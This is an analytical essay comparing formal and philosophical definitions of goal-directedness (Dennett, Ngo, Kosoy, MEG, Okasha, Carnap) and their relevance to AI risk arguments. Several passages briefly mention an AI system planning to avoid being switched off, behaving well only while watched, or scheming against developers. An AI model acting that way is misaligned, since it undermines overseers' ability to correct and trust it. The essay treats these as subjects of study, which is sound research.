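Dennett's intentional stance passes the explainability test almost by definition, since it counts a system as goal-directed when attributing beliefs and desires to it helps predict its behavior. It also does well on generalization, because Dennett expects a system with rich enough senses to adjust when its surroundings change. But it leaves "goal" undefined and relies on the everyday idea of a desire, which works for people but gives little guidance about a liver or a neural network.

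The reviewers' main complaint was that nobody had stated Dennett's intentional stance formally. Suppose an opponent who assumes a chess program wants to win can guess 60% of its moves within seconds, while someone who runs a copy of the code gets every move right but needs an hour. Dennett does not say how to weigh the stance's speed against the code's accuracy, or how many wrong predictions the stance can make before it fails.

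The reviewers thought this mattered because people readily take the intentional stance. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and rephrasing what users typed. A short list of rules explained everything it did, yet users quickly became attached to it. Attributing desires to ELIZA would not have predicted its replies better than the rules did, so it is not a counterexample to Dennett. But it shows that an observer's willingness to take the stance is poor evidence that the stance works, which is a good reason to want a formal measure.

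Ngo also objected that the stance yields predictions only if the observer already knows which goals are likely. We know this for people and familiar machines, but not for a network with a trillion parameters. One reader replied that goals have a special structure, such as being compressible, so there are not many to consider. That helps less than it seems to, since there are about a trillion different descriptions just 40 bits long.

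The intentional stance now has several formal versions, but they disagree about cases as simple as a thermostat. Orseau and his co-authors published theirs, the comparison of agents with devices, before the review appeared. McGregor and colleagues call a system an "as-if agent", relative to a theory of rationality and a set of cognitive parameters, if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that the theory recommends. In their own theory, a rational agent maximizes the probability that some goal event will happen. MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as an alternative to the agents-and-devices comparison that can measure goals concerning any variable in a causal model.

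### Adding a utility function

The second definition counts a system as goal-directed if the most efficient way to describe its behavior is as maximizing a utility function. The definition specifies what a goal is and excludes Shah's twitching robot. The reviewers left open how to measure a description's simplicity.

Kosoy pointed out a difficulty with the obvious measure, the length of the shortest computer program. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. The instruction "do whatever is best for the utility function U, given the beliefs ζ" is itself a description of a policy π. So if a computer can carry out the instruction,

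K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c

where c is the fixed length of a general planning program. However clever the system is, describing it by its goal and beliefs can never save more than c bits over the shortest mechanical description. The same limit appeared in the comparison of thermostats, once a device could contain a planner.

Shah wrote in a summary of the review that this definition does well on all five tests, but that seems too generous on far-sightedness. "Eat the nearest sugar" is at least as simple a goal as "store enough food for winter", and it may describe an animal's behaviour just as efficiently. The definition needs a separate condition about timescale to pass that test.

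### Ngo's six traits

Ngo instead listed internal traits of the system. He treated each trait as a matter of degree and offered the list as a starting point, not a precise definition.

| Trait | What the system does | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model trained on third-person data that leaves itself out |
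| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering program that considers only the order in which to solve subproblems |
| Consequentialism | Chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps a promise whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are distant in space or time | An assistant that considers only its user's next request |
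| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person torn between an impulse and a considered aim |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan when circumstances change | Fabre's wasp, which inspected her burrow again each time he moved the cricket |

Ngo thought a calculator probably has none of these traits, while a satellite navigation program is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it changes the route when traffic builds up.

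Scale depends on both the goal and how the system thinks about it. In a discussion with readers, Ngo gave the example of someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but most people never consider it, and not only because of the expense. They want to get a coffee in the ordinary way, not to maximize the probability of having one. An AI system might treat its goals similarly.

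The reviewers left self-awareness out of their tests because they found no other source that made it a condition of goal-directedness. A falcon can pursue a pigeon without any concept of itself. The condition makes more sense given that Ngo wanted to identify systems that might seek power over people. A machine that fetches coffee can plan to avoid being switched off only if it understands that it is a machine and that somebody could switch it off. Self-awareness therefore seems necessary for one dangerous way of pursuing a goal, but unnecessary for having a goal.

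Ngo's treatment of goals is harder to assess. He defines them in terms of the system's own concepts, which may concern outcomes, rules or its own thoughts. This avoids the problem of utility functions that fit any behaviour, but the concepts are difficult to identify. Suppose developers reward an AI system for solving mathematical problems, and it never has a chance to acquire more computers during training. Its goal could be to solve problems by thinking about them or by any available means. Both goals fit its behaviour in training. To tell which it has, researchers would have to find the relevant concept inside the system, but they have no agreed account of what a concept in a neural network is. Even if a probe detected one, the system might not use it to choose its actions, as with the maze maps that researchers read from a language model's activity.

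The reviewers expected efficiency to follow from planning, consequentialism and flexibility, but it does so only if the system judges its plans accurately. A beginner at chess may consider as many moves as an expert, choose moves by their expected results and change plans readily, yet still play badly because she misjudges the positions. The two players may be equally goal-directed by Ngo's list. This is a reasonable verdict, but it means efficiency does not automatically increase with the six traits.

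### Kosoy's formula

Kosoy's definition starts from the idea that a policy shows goal-directed intelligence if it is hard to do as well without a complicated program. A policy π has a score of at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior ζ such that, for every policy π′,

if E_ζ[U | π′] ≥ E_ζ[U | π], then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

The symbols have these meanings:

- E_ζ[U | π] is the average utility that π achieves across the environments in ζ, weighted by their probabilities.
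- K(π′) and K(U) are the lengths of the shortest programs for the rival policy and for the utility function.
- ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, and more to those with shorter programs.
- D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(ζ₀/ζ) when ζ₀ supplies the environments. It is a penalty, in bits, for beliefs that neglect possibilities ζ₀ takes seriously.

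In words, anything that matches the policy's performance on some goal must take at least g more bits to describe than the goal does, counting the penalty for unusual beliefs in the goal's total.

Scores under this definition can exceed the limit of c bits that applies to the simple comparison of lengths. To keep the penalty finite, ζ must allow for every environment that ζ₀ allows for, and no computer program can plan perfectly for all of them. Kosoy calls a policy that no program can match, and whose score is therefore infinite, "perfectly" goal-directed. Every program has a finite score, because a policy always matches itself, so g can be at most K(π) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ).

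Kosoy gave the reviewers a short proof that, for two policies with the same goal and prior, a higher score guarantees better performance. Let C = D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U), and suppose π₁ scores g₁ and π₂ scores less than g₁.

1. Since π₂ scores less than g₁, some policy π does at least as well as π₂ with a program shorter than C + g₁.
2. Since π₁ scores g₁, every policy that does at least as well as π₁ needs a program of at least C + g₁ bits.
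3. So π does worse than π₁, and π₂, which does no better than π, also does worse than π₁.

The converse is slightly weaker, because better performance never lowers the score but does not always raise it. In the following invented example, the goal and prior together take 60 bits.

| Share of games won | Shortest program that does at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 bits | 40 |
| 70% | 160 bits | 100 |
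| 80% | 160 bits | 100 |
| 95% | 300 bits | 240 |

The players who win 70% and 80% get the same score because no program shorter than 160 bits wins even 70%. The reviewers therefore had good reason to say that the definition passes the efficiency part of the competence test, but only for systems that get their scores from the same goal, since the proof does not apply to other comparisons.

The reviewers were less convinced about explainability. They expected a policy that a goal explains well to have a short description, whereas a high score guarantees only that the policy's description is long. But that length should be compared with the length of the goal's description. If a policy takes 10,000 bits to specify and its goal takes 100, the goal is useful because the policy is so complicated. The doubt is still justified, because a policy with a finite score need not be the best one for its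 goal. Knowing the goal therefore sets a standard of performance without predicting each action.

### Can the prior contain the policy?

Kosoy wanted to exclude two tricks that make any behaviour optimal. One is to write the policy into the utility function, as in Shah's construction. The definition prevents this because K(U) is then about as large as K(π), so the score is close to 0. The other is to write the policy into the prior, by assuming that any other behaviour leads to disaster. Kosoy thought the definition prevented this too, but a simple calculation suggests it doesn't.

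Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times to choose a robot's twitches, so the twitches take about 1,000 bits to describe. Let the goal be to receive a prize at the end, which might take 50 bits to describe. Let ζ give half its weight to ζ₀ and half to a world where the prize comes only after exactly those 1,000 twitches. Then ζ gives every environment at least half the probability that ζ₀ does, so the penalty is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

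The robot's chance of the prize is at least one half. A policy that gets any twitch wrong can win only in the other half of the prior, where no policy is certain to win, so its chance is below one half. Matching the robot therefore takes about 1,000 bits, and the robot scores roughly

1,000 − 50 − 1 = 949.

A high score for random twitching also conflicts with Kosoy's conjecture that chance is unlikely to produce goal-directed intelligence. The score is high because the penalty hardly depends on how complicated the special world is. If the penalty were the full length of the prior's description, about 1,000 bits, the robot's advantage would disappear. Kosoy has said that a later version of the definition is probably close to correct but that its details are open to dispute. The penalty is one detail that needs to change for the definition to pass the test for goals.

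### A rock, a thermostat and two players

Neither Ngo nor Kosoy gave verdicts on the rock, the thermostat or the two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the verdicts below are new applications of their definitions.

Neither the rock nor the thermostat has any of the traits on Ngo's list. The thermostat responds to changes in temperature but has no plan to revise. The minimax program compares possible lines of play, chooses by their results and reconsiders after every reply, so within the game it has planning, consequentialism, coherence and flexibility. Its scale is tiny, since a game lasts at most nine moves, and its self-awareness amounts to keeping track of which moves are its own. The lookup table has none of the traits because, although it has a correct response to every position, it never considers a plan.

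These verdicts match Shah's intuition about the two players. The list is less helpful when systems are strong in different traits. The woman who sleeps through her morning run ranks far above the minimax program in self-awareness and scale but below it in coherence, and Ngo gives no rule for combining the traits.

The next table applies Kosoy's definition using invented lengths and the most natural goal for each system: staying put, keeping near the set temperature, and winning or at least drawing. The upper limit is K(π) − K(U), before any penalty for the prior.

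| System | Length as written | Shortest program with the same policy | Length of the goal | Upper limit on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| Thermostat | 40 bits | 40 bits | 40 bits | 0 |
| Minimax player | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 400 bits | 600 |
| Lookup table | 18,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 400 bits | 600 |

The rock and the thermostat get no credit for these goals, which is close to Bennett's view of the thermostat. But this result may not hold in another programming language, because changing the language can change every length by a fixed amount. Kosoy counts this limit on the effect as an advantage, and it is one for a score of thousands of bits. For a thermostat, the change could be larger than the score.

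### The same policy and a short planner

The two players must have the same score, because the definition depends only on the policy. Writing out the table takes 18,000 bits, but this doesn't affect the score, because K(π) is the length of the shortest program that plays the same moves, and the minimax program is one of those. Anyone who thinks that only the minimax player has a goal must reject Kosoy's definition or add a condition about how the system works.

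Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, assign the score to a program's source code instead. For a given prior and measure of loss, their version is

g = −log₂ (probability that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well as the program's own).

This definition has the same form as Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, with policies in place of outcomes. The source code matters because it helps locate the program in the physical universe, and because a program's goals may refer to the program itself. Kosoy has suggested that considering the source code may be only a minor departure from judging behaviour. The definition does not directly reward a program for searching.

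Another of Kosoy's proposals could distinguish the players. It gives an agent access to a separate computer and counts the calculations the agent runs there as part of its policy. A minimax player that searched on this computer would have a different policy from the table, even if both made the same moves. But a minimax player that searched only internally would still be indistinguishable from the table, and it seems odd for a goal to depend on which computer does the work.

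A behavioural score would be a more reliable guide to a system's internals if agent-like behaviour could arise only from an agent-like structure. In 2022 Wentworth described what a theorem to that effect might look like. *towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* reports on a project that worked on this question but was too short to find and prove such a theorem. The lookup table shows that the theorem would need further conditions, perhaps a limit on the program's size.

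Short planning programs also limit the score itself. Suppose that a planner of p bits, given a description of U, can match a system's performance. The combined program takes about K(U) + p bits, so the score for that goal is at most

K(U) + p − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ) ≤ p.

The length of the goal cancels out. Given the rules and unlimited time, a minimax program that searches to the end of the game can play both chess and noughts and crosses. If the rules are part of the utility function, perfect play at either game therefore has the same upper limit, the length of the planner. The same limit applies to Stockfish, because the minimax program would play at least as well.

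Kosoy's original proposal accounted for computing time by using a broader measure of complexity. It adds terms for the time and memory needed to prepare a program and to run it, and takes the logarithm of the times. But if each doubling of the running time adds one bit, a search through 10⁴⁴ chess positions adds only log₂ 10⁴⁴, or about 146 bits. To make chess much harder than noughts and crosses on this scale, someone has to give time more weight, and the definition does not say how much.

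### Which definitions did the reviewers prefer?

The reviewers concluded that the utility-function version of the intentional stance and Kosoy's formula were the most promising. This does not follow from the scores alone, since only Ngo's list passed the far-sightedness test and the reviewers found little wrong with it. Their main objection to Ngo's list was that it describes how goal-directedness emerges more than what goal-directedness implies, so it is less useful than Dennett's stance for predicting a system's behaviour.

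Ngo defended his approach by arguing that nobody yet had an artificial general intelligence to observe, so forecasts had to start from how training might produce such traits. He added that a deceptive system could behave well while people were watching, and that developers who found a dangerous goal would need to know what had produced it so they could change the training. One reviewer answered that researchers first need a definition they can check in a given system, and can then study which kinds of training produce goal-directedness. Ngo thought the two tasks had to proceed together, with researchers repeatedly revising the definition in response to examples and counterexamples.

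Adam Shimi, one of the reviewers, later supervised another project on the concept, announced in the forum post *Goal-directedness*. Kosoy continued to develop the formal approach. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, still lists as an open problem how to tell which systems are agents, and of what kind, without assuming a utility function in advance. It rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a system wants, and proposes work on an "Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure" that would quantify how agent-like any policy is.

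## How much should intuitions about cases count?

Kosoy's formula gives the lookup table and the minimax player the same score, which conflicts with Shah's intuition that only the minimax player has a goal. One could reject either the formula or the intuition. Kosoy has compared intuitions in philosophy to experimental data in science, and thinks that a definition should mostly agree with our intuitions in simple and obvious cases. The 2021 reviewers adopted this comparison and added that a definition may contradict one basic intuition only if it agrees well with most of the others.

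### Intuitions as data

In *Intuition and Observation*, a paper about mathematics, Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023) argue that intuitions differ from observations because scientists agree on the data their theories have to explain. People also agree about some cases of goal-directedness. Hardly anyone disputes the verdicts on the falcon and the stone, so these can serve as data. But Dennett and Bennett disagree about the thermostat after long and careful thought, which makes it a poor test of any definition.

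How reliable intuitions need to be depends on how people use them. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, argues that one cannot judge whether intuitions are good evidence without asking which theories they support and by what kind of inference. A calculation with invented figures illustrates this. Suppose that each considered judgement has a 95% chance of being right, that errors are independent, and that someone tests a correct definition on 20 cases. The definition agrees with all 20 judgements with a probability of only

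0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

Someone who rejects a definition because of a single counterexample would therefore reject the correct one almost two times in three. If they tolerated up to two mismatches instead, they would keep the correct definition 92% of the time, and a definition that is wrong about six of the cases less than 0.01% of the time.

This supports the reviewers' rule, provided the errors are independent. If people tend to see goals where there are none, many of their verdicts will be wrong in the same direction, and adding cases will not correct the error.

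### Starting from the arguments about AI risk

Daniel Kokotajlo, who commented on the review, disliked the method of collecting requirements from what people had written. He wanted to look for a definition that makes sense of the standard arguments about AI risk, and to conclude that the arguments are wrong if there isn't one.

Shimi also wanted to assess these arguments, but thought it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition could make them work. He preferred to formalize the cluster of concepts that people seem to have in mind and check whether the arguments hold for it. If they didn't, he would count that as strong evidence against them, though he expected them to hold. Kokotajlo replied that it would be better evidence to try hard to find a concept that makes the arguments work, and fail.

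Shimi had already tried starting from the arguments. In one of them, Stephen Omohundro concludes that AI systems with goals will try to improve themselves. Shimi found that the argument relies on the premise that a goal-directed system does whatever helps it reach its goal, which is roughly what he was trying to define. So he went back to intuitions.

He may have given up too soon. Nobody would discover by thinking about falcons that a machine needs self-awareness to resist being switched off.

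Kokotajlo's method has a different weakness. The premises of the argument for risk are that advanced AI will be goal-directed and that goal-directed AI is dangerous. If "goal-directed" means maximizing some utility function, the first premise is trivially true, but the second is false because a harmless rock qualifies. If it means resisting correction, the second premise is almost true by definition, but the first needs a lot of evidence. A definition supports the argument only if both premises are plausible under it.

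The two sides later moved closer together. Kokotajlo said that intuitions should guide the search for a definition but not serve as a test it must pass. Shimi agreed that a definition could discard some intuitions if it worked for the arguments about risk. Ngo doubted that the two methods were ever distinct, because anyone who starts from intuitions must choose between those about people and those about superintelligent machines. He compared goal-directedness to democracy, which has no formal definition either, and recommended working out which cluster of traits is most useful.

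Shah had doubted that a definition based on explanation says much about AI risk, but he accepted that the five tests might be useful in research. When choosing between finished definitions, though, he would pick the one that makes the argument for AI risk strongest. The reviewers suggested that people's intuitions are better calibrated for systems whose behavior is well explained by goals, and that forecasts about these systems therefore deserve more confidence.

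A better defence of explanation comes from Joe Carlsmith, who writes about whether AI systems might scheme against their developers. He observes that most discussion of AI alignment assumes that some advanced AIs will be well predicted by treating them as goal-directed. A definition based on prediction would then identify the systems under discussion. It would not show that anyone will build such a system or that its goals would be dangerous, so Shah's doubt is partly justified.

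### Is there one kind of thing to define?

Using intuitions as data also assumes that they concern something real. Okasha points out that Mayr and Nagel, despite their different accounts, both took for granted that they knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases. They assumed that goal-directedness was a natural kind, a class like gold whose members belong together because of what they are like and not because of how people see them. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt this.

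His first reason is that biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed", although they use "function" all the time. He recognizes that this is weak evidence, because a biologist can attribute a goal without using the term.

The second reason is that the supposed members of the class are very different. They include the growth of an embryo, the control of body temperature, foraging, writing an article and the running of an engine. A biologist who learns how a salmon finds its stream learns nothing about how a salamander regrows a leg. This is his best argument, but he overlooks that some knowledge does transfer. For example, the mathematics of feedback applies both to the light-seeking machine that overshoots and to the patient whose hand swings. Feedback may be a natural kind even if goal-directedness, which is supposed to cover more, is not.

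Okasha's third reason is that many psychological studies suggest people have an inbuilt tendency, from a young age, to see purposes where there are none. He suggests that a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's development may have nothing in common except that both remind us of someone pursuing or planning for a goal. If so, people are projecting goal-directedness onto nature. But a tendency to see too many goals doesn't show that there are none.

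Okasha thinks that goal-directedness could still be a natural kind if goal-directed processes share an internal mechanism, and his best candidate is an inner representation of the goal. But Mohamady El-Gaby and his colleagues found that mice learning a task encode their progress through it at each step, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer from this that the mice need no explicit representation of the goal. One could reply that tracking progress is itself a way of representing where the task ends.

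If no shared mechanism exists, or if one exists but picks out the "wrong" class of processes, Okasha would conclude that there is no natural kind. But calling a class wrong treats the traditional list as data, which is what he questioned. If biologists found a mechanism common to falcons, salmon and people but absent from embryos, they could remove embryos from the list rather than conclude that there is no natural kind.

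### How people attribute goals

ELIZA's users showed how readily people treat a simple program as if it had a mind. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) used a questionnaire to study this tendency with a humanoid robot called iCub. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of the robot and two explanations of its behaviour, one mechanical, such as calibration, and one mental, such as curiosity. Participants moved a slider between the two explanations, from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

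The average score was 40.7, so people leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. Averages for single scenarios ranged from 10 to 78, although the robot and its facial expression were the same in all of them. Most of the participants (89) had no experience with robots. Of these, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. They also tended to choose one explanation or the other for each scenario rather than the middle of the scale.

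Marchesi and colleagues analyzed which answers went together and report no difference between scenarios with and without people. But the averages they list for each scenario suggest that there is a difference.

| People shown with the robot | Number of scenarios | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 35 |
| One | 11 | 54 |
| Two | 2 | 29 |

The presence of one person may have made the robot's behaviour look more purposeful, but the comparison does not establish this because the scenarios also differed in what the robot did and how the explanations were worded.

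The study has other limits. When 14 philosophy graduates rated the first draft of the explanations from 0 (mechanical) to 10 (mental), the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, so the experimenters had to rewrite many of them. They also could not properly compare the robot with a human, because explaining a person's behaviour by the calibration of motors sounded absurd. In an earlier experiment they describe, people explained a robot's behaviour in much the same mental terms as a person's but were less confident about the robot.

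People also differ in how readily they attribute intentions to robots. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a further test to measure these differences.

Researchers may face the same problem when they search AI agents' written reasoning for goals that depart from the agents' instructions. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this method is highly subjective and depends on what the readers imagine would happen in real use. Researchers can reduce the subjectivity by having several people judge each record independently and by testing whether the inferred goal predicts what the agent does next.

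These findings are a reason to distrust quick verdicts about unfamiliar machines. They are less relevant to the standard test cases, because the photographs did not show how iCub worked and the experimenters had tried to make both explanations plausible, whereas a philosopher who judges a thermostat or a lookup table knows exactly how it works.

Learning how a system works can also correct a verdict about it. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to plan the route in advance. Okasha describes experiments showing that the spider instead follows a simple rule based on horizontal lines in its field of vision. This refutes the claim that it plans, but leaves open whether it has the goal of reaching its prey. Verdicts that we still hold after learning how a system works deserve more weight than first impressions.

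Intuitions about imaginary cases are harder to correct, because nobody can run an experiment on the cases. Ngo thought examples should focus on systems people could actually build, not on Block's conversation machine. *What really lives in the swamp?* defends the use of outlandish cases, such as Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance. It argues that such cases can illustrate how scientists reason, even though they are not examples of a scientific kind. Block's machine is useful in this way, since it shows that no test of behaviour can rule out a large enough lookup table. This holds whether or not anyone trusts the intuition that the machine lacks intelligence.

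### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and that several equally good attributions of goals can coexist if each predicts well in its own context.

Besides cases such as the stone and the black hole, they rely on the problem of how finely to state a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be willing to wait. In general, if a list of conditions p₁, …, pₙ describes one goal, adding pₙ₊₁ gives a narrower one, and the same behaviour may fit both. They also ask whether owning the legal rights to some cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining it.

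Experiments can answer some of these questions. Suppose the cheese in MacDermott and colleagues' grid is cheddar in half the trials and mozzarella in the other half, and mice can smell which it is. One mouse always goes to the cheese. Another always goes to cheddar but moves at random when the cheese is mozzarella. Their MEG scores would be as follows.

| Mouse | Goal of getting any cheese | Goal of getting cheddar |
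|---|---|---|
| Goes to both cheeses | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Goes only to cheddar | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The broader goal fits the first mouse better and the narrower goal fits the second. If every trial used cheddar, both mice would score 0.69 for both goals, and nobody could tell which goal fit which mouse better. Testing more kinds of circumstances therefore narrows the range of possible goals, but never to one. Someone must also think of a goal before testing it, and it is much harder to think of a language model's possible goals than a mouse's.

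A measure can depend on a model without being arbitrary. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Goal-directedness is harder to compare across models than speed is across reference frames, because no formula converts a score under one model into a score under another. But some models are wrong about the system, and anyone can check this. For example, a model that lets a stone choose whether to leave its place misdescribes the stone.

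The remaining choices matter most in borderline cases. The simple thermostat's odds were even, so a change of programming language could tip them either way, which makes the verdict arbitrary. If a more capable thermostat starts with odds of a million to one in favour of a goal, a change worth 10 bits against it still leaves odds of about 1,000 to one in favour, so the verdict stays the same.

*Goal-directedness* suggests requiring this stability, so that small changes in the environment, the behaviour or the available information do not greatly change the score. This is sensible but needs exceptions, because a small discovery can rightly change a verdict. In the post's example, an agent collects some of a set of apparently identical objects, seemingly at random. If someone found that it takes only the magnetic ones, a goal would then explain its behaviour well.

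Rajcic and Søgaard propose observing AI agents in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect their goals. Researchers could record features such as persistence without assuming that the agents have intentions. This would be useful for safety, but it still requires a model, since researchers must decide which outcome an agent is persisting towards in order to record persistence. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures may have practical value, as long as people state the measures' assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

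### Carnap's standards for a replacement

If the everyday concept of a goal is too vague to measure, one can replace it with a more exact one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, describes four standards for the new concept, each of which is a matter of degree:

- **Similarity.** It should preserve the uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose at hand.
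- **Exactness.** It should belong to a clear and precise language, often a mathematical one.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should be useful in theories, for example in stating general laws.
- **Simplicity.** It should be as simple as the other three standards allow.

Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted" between the old concept and the new one. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales because it was more useful in their research. A new concept can also decide cases that the old one left open.

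On this view, a definition may contradict a verdict if the verdict is not among the uses the definition was meant to preserve and giving it up makes the definition more useful. Exactness alone does not justify contradicting a verdict. A definition on which everything maximizes some utility function is exact, but it contradicts the verdict that a stone has no goals without becoming more useful, because the stone's supposed goal predicts only what we already knew.

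| Verdict to overrule | Possible gain | Is overruling it legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| A stone has no goal | None | No |
| A marble in a bowl has no goal | One theory of stable outcomes covers marbles, trees and builders | Yes, though a new term such as Flint's avoids confusion |
| A lookup table has no goal | An opponent can predict its play without knowing how it works | Yes for predicting ordinary games, but not for predicting play under new rules |

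No such justification is necessary for the simple thermostat, because there is no agreed verdict to overrule.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many of these problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and disappear when stated precisely. His reply fits the dispute over the thermostat, since Dennett and Bennett agree about everything the thermostat does. It is less convincing for the question of whether anything can be good or bad for a machine, which a precise definition of "goal" might not answer.

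### Different definitions for different purposes

Carnap allowed several replacements for the same concept, and his work on confirmation shows why this can help. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "the evidence confirms the hypothesis" can mean that the evidence makes the hypothesis probable, or only that it raises the hypothesis's probability. A medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the disease in the second sense but not the first. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap avoided this result by showing that some of the principles were about one sense and some about the other.

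Some of the conflicts over goal-directedness also arise because people need definitions for different purposes. A bacterium is more flexible than a rigid thirty-year planner but less far-sighted, so the two requirements rank them in opposite orders, but nobody needs a single ranking of both. A biologist can ignore timescale, and a psychologist can require a representation of the outcome. Someone assessing the risk that an AI system will resist correction needs a definition that covers long-term planning and the system's knowledge of its own situation.

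Having several definitions of "goal-directed" makes it easier to switch from one to another partway through an argument. For example, an AI agent that finishes its task despite interruptions is persistent, and may meet the biologist's definition. Concluding that it would also resist being switched off requires separate evidence that it meets the stricter definition used for assessing risk.
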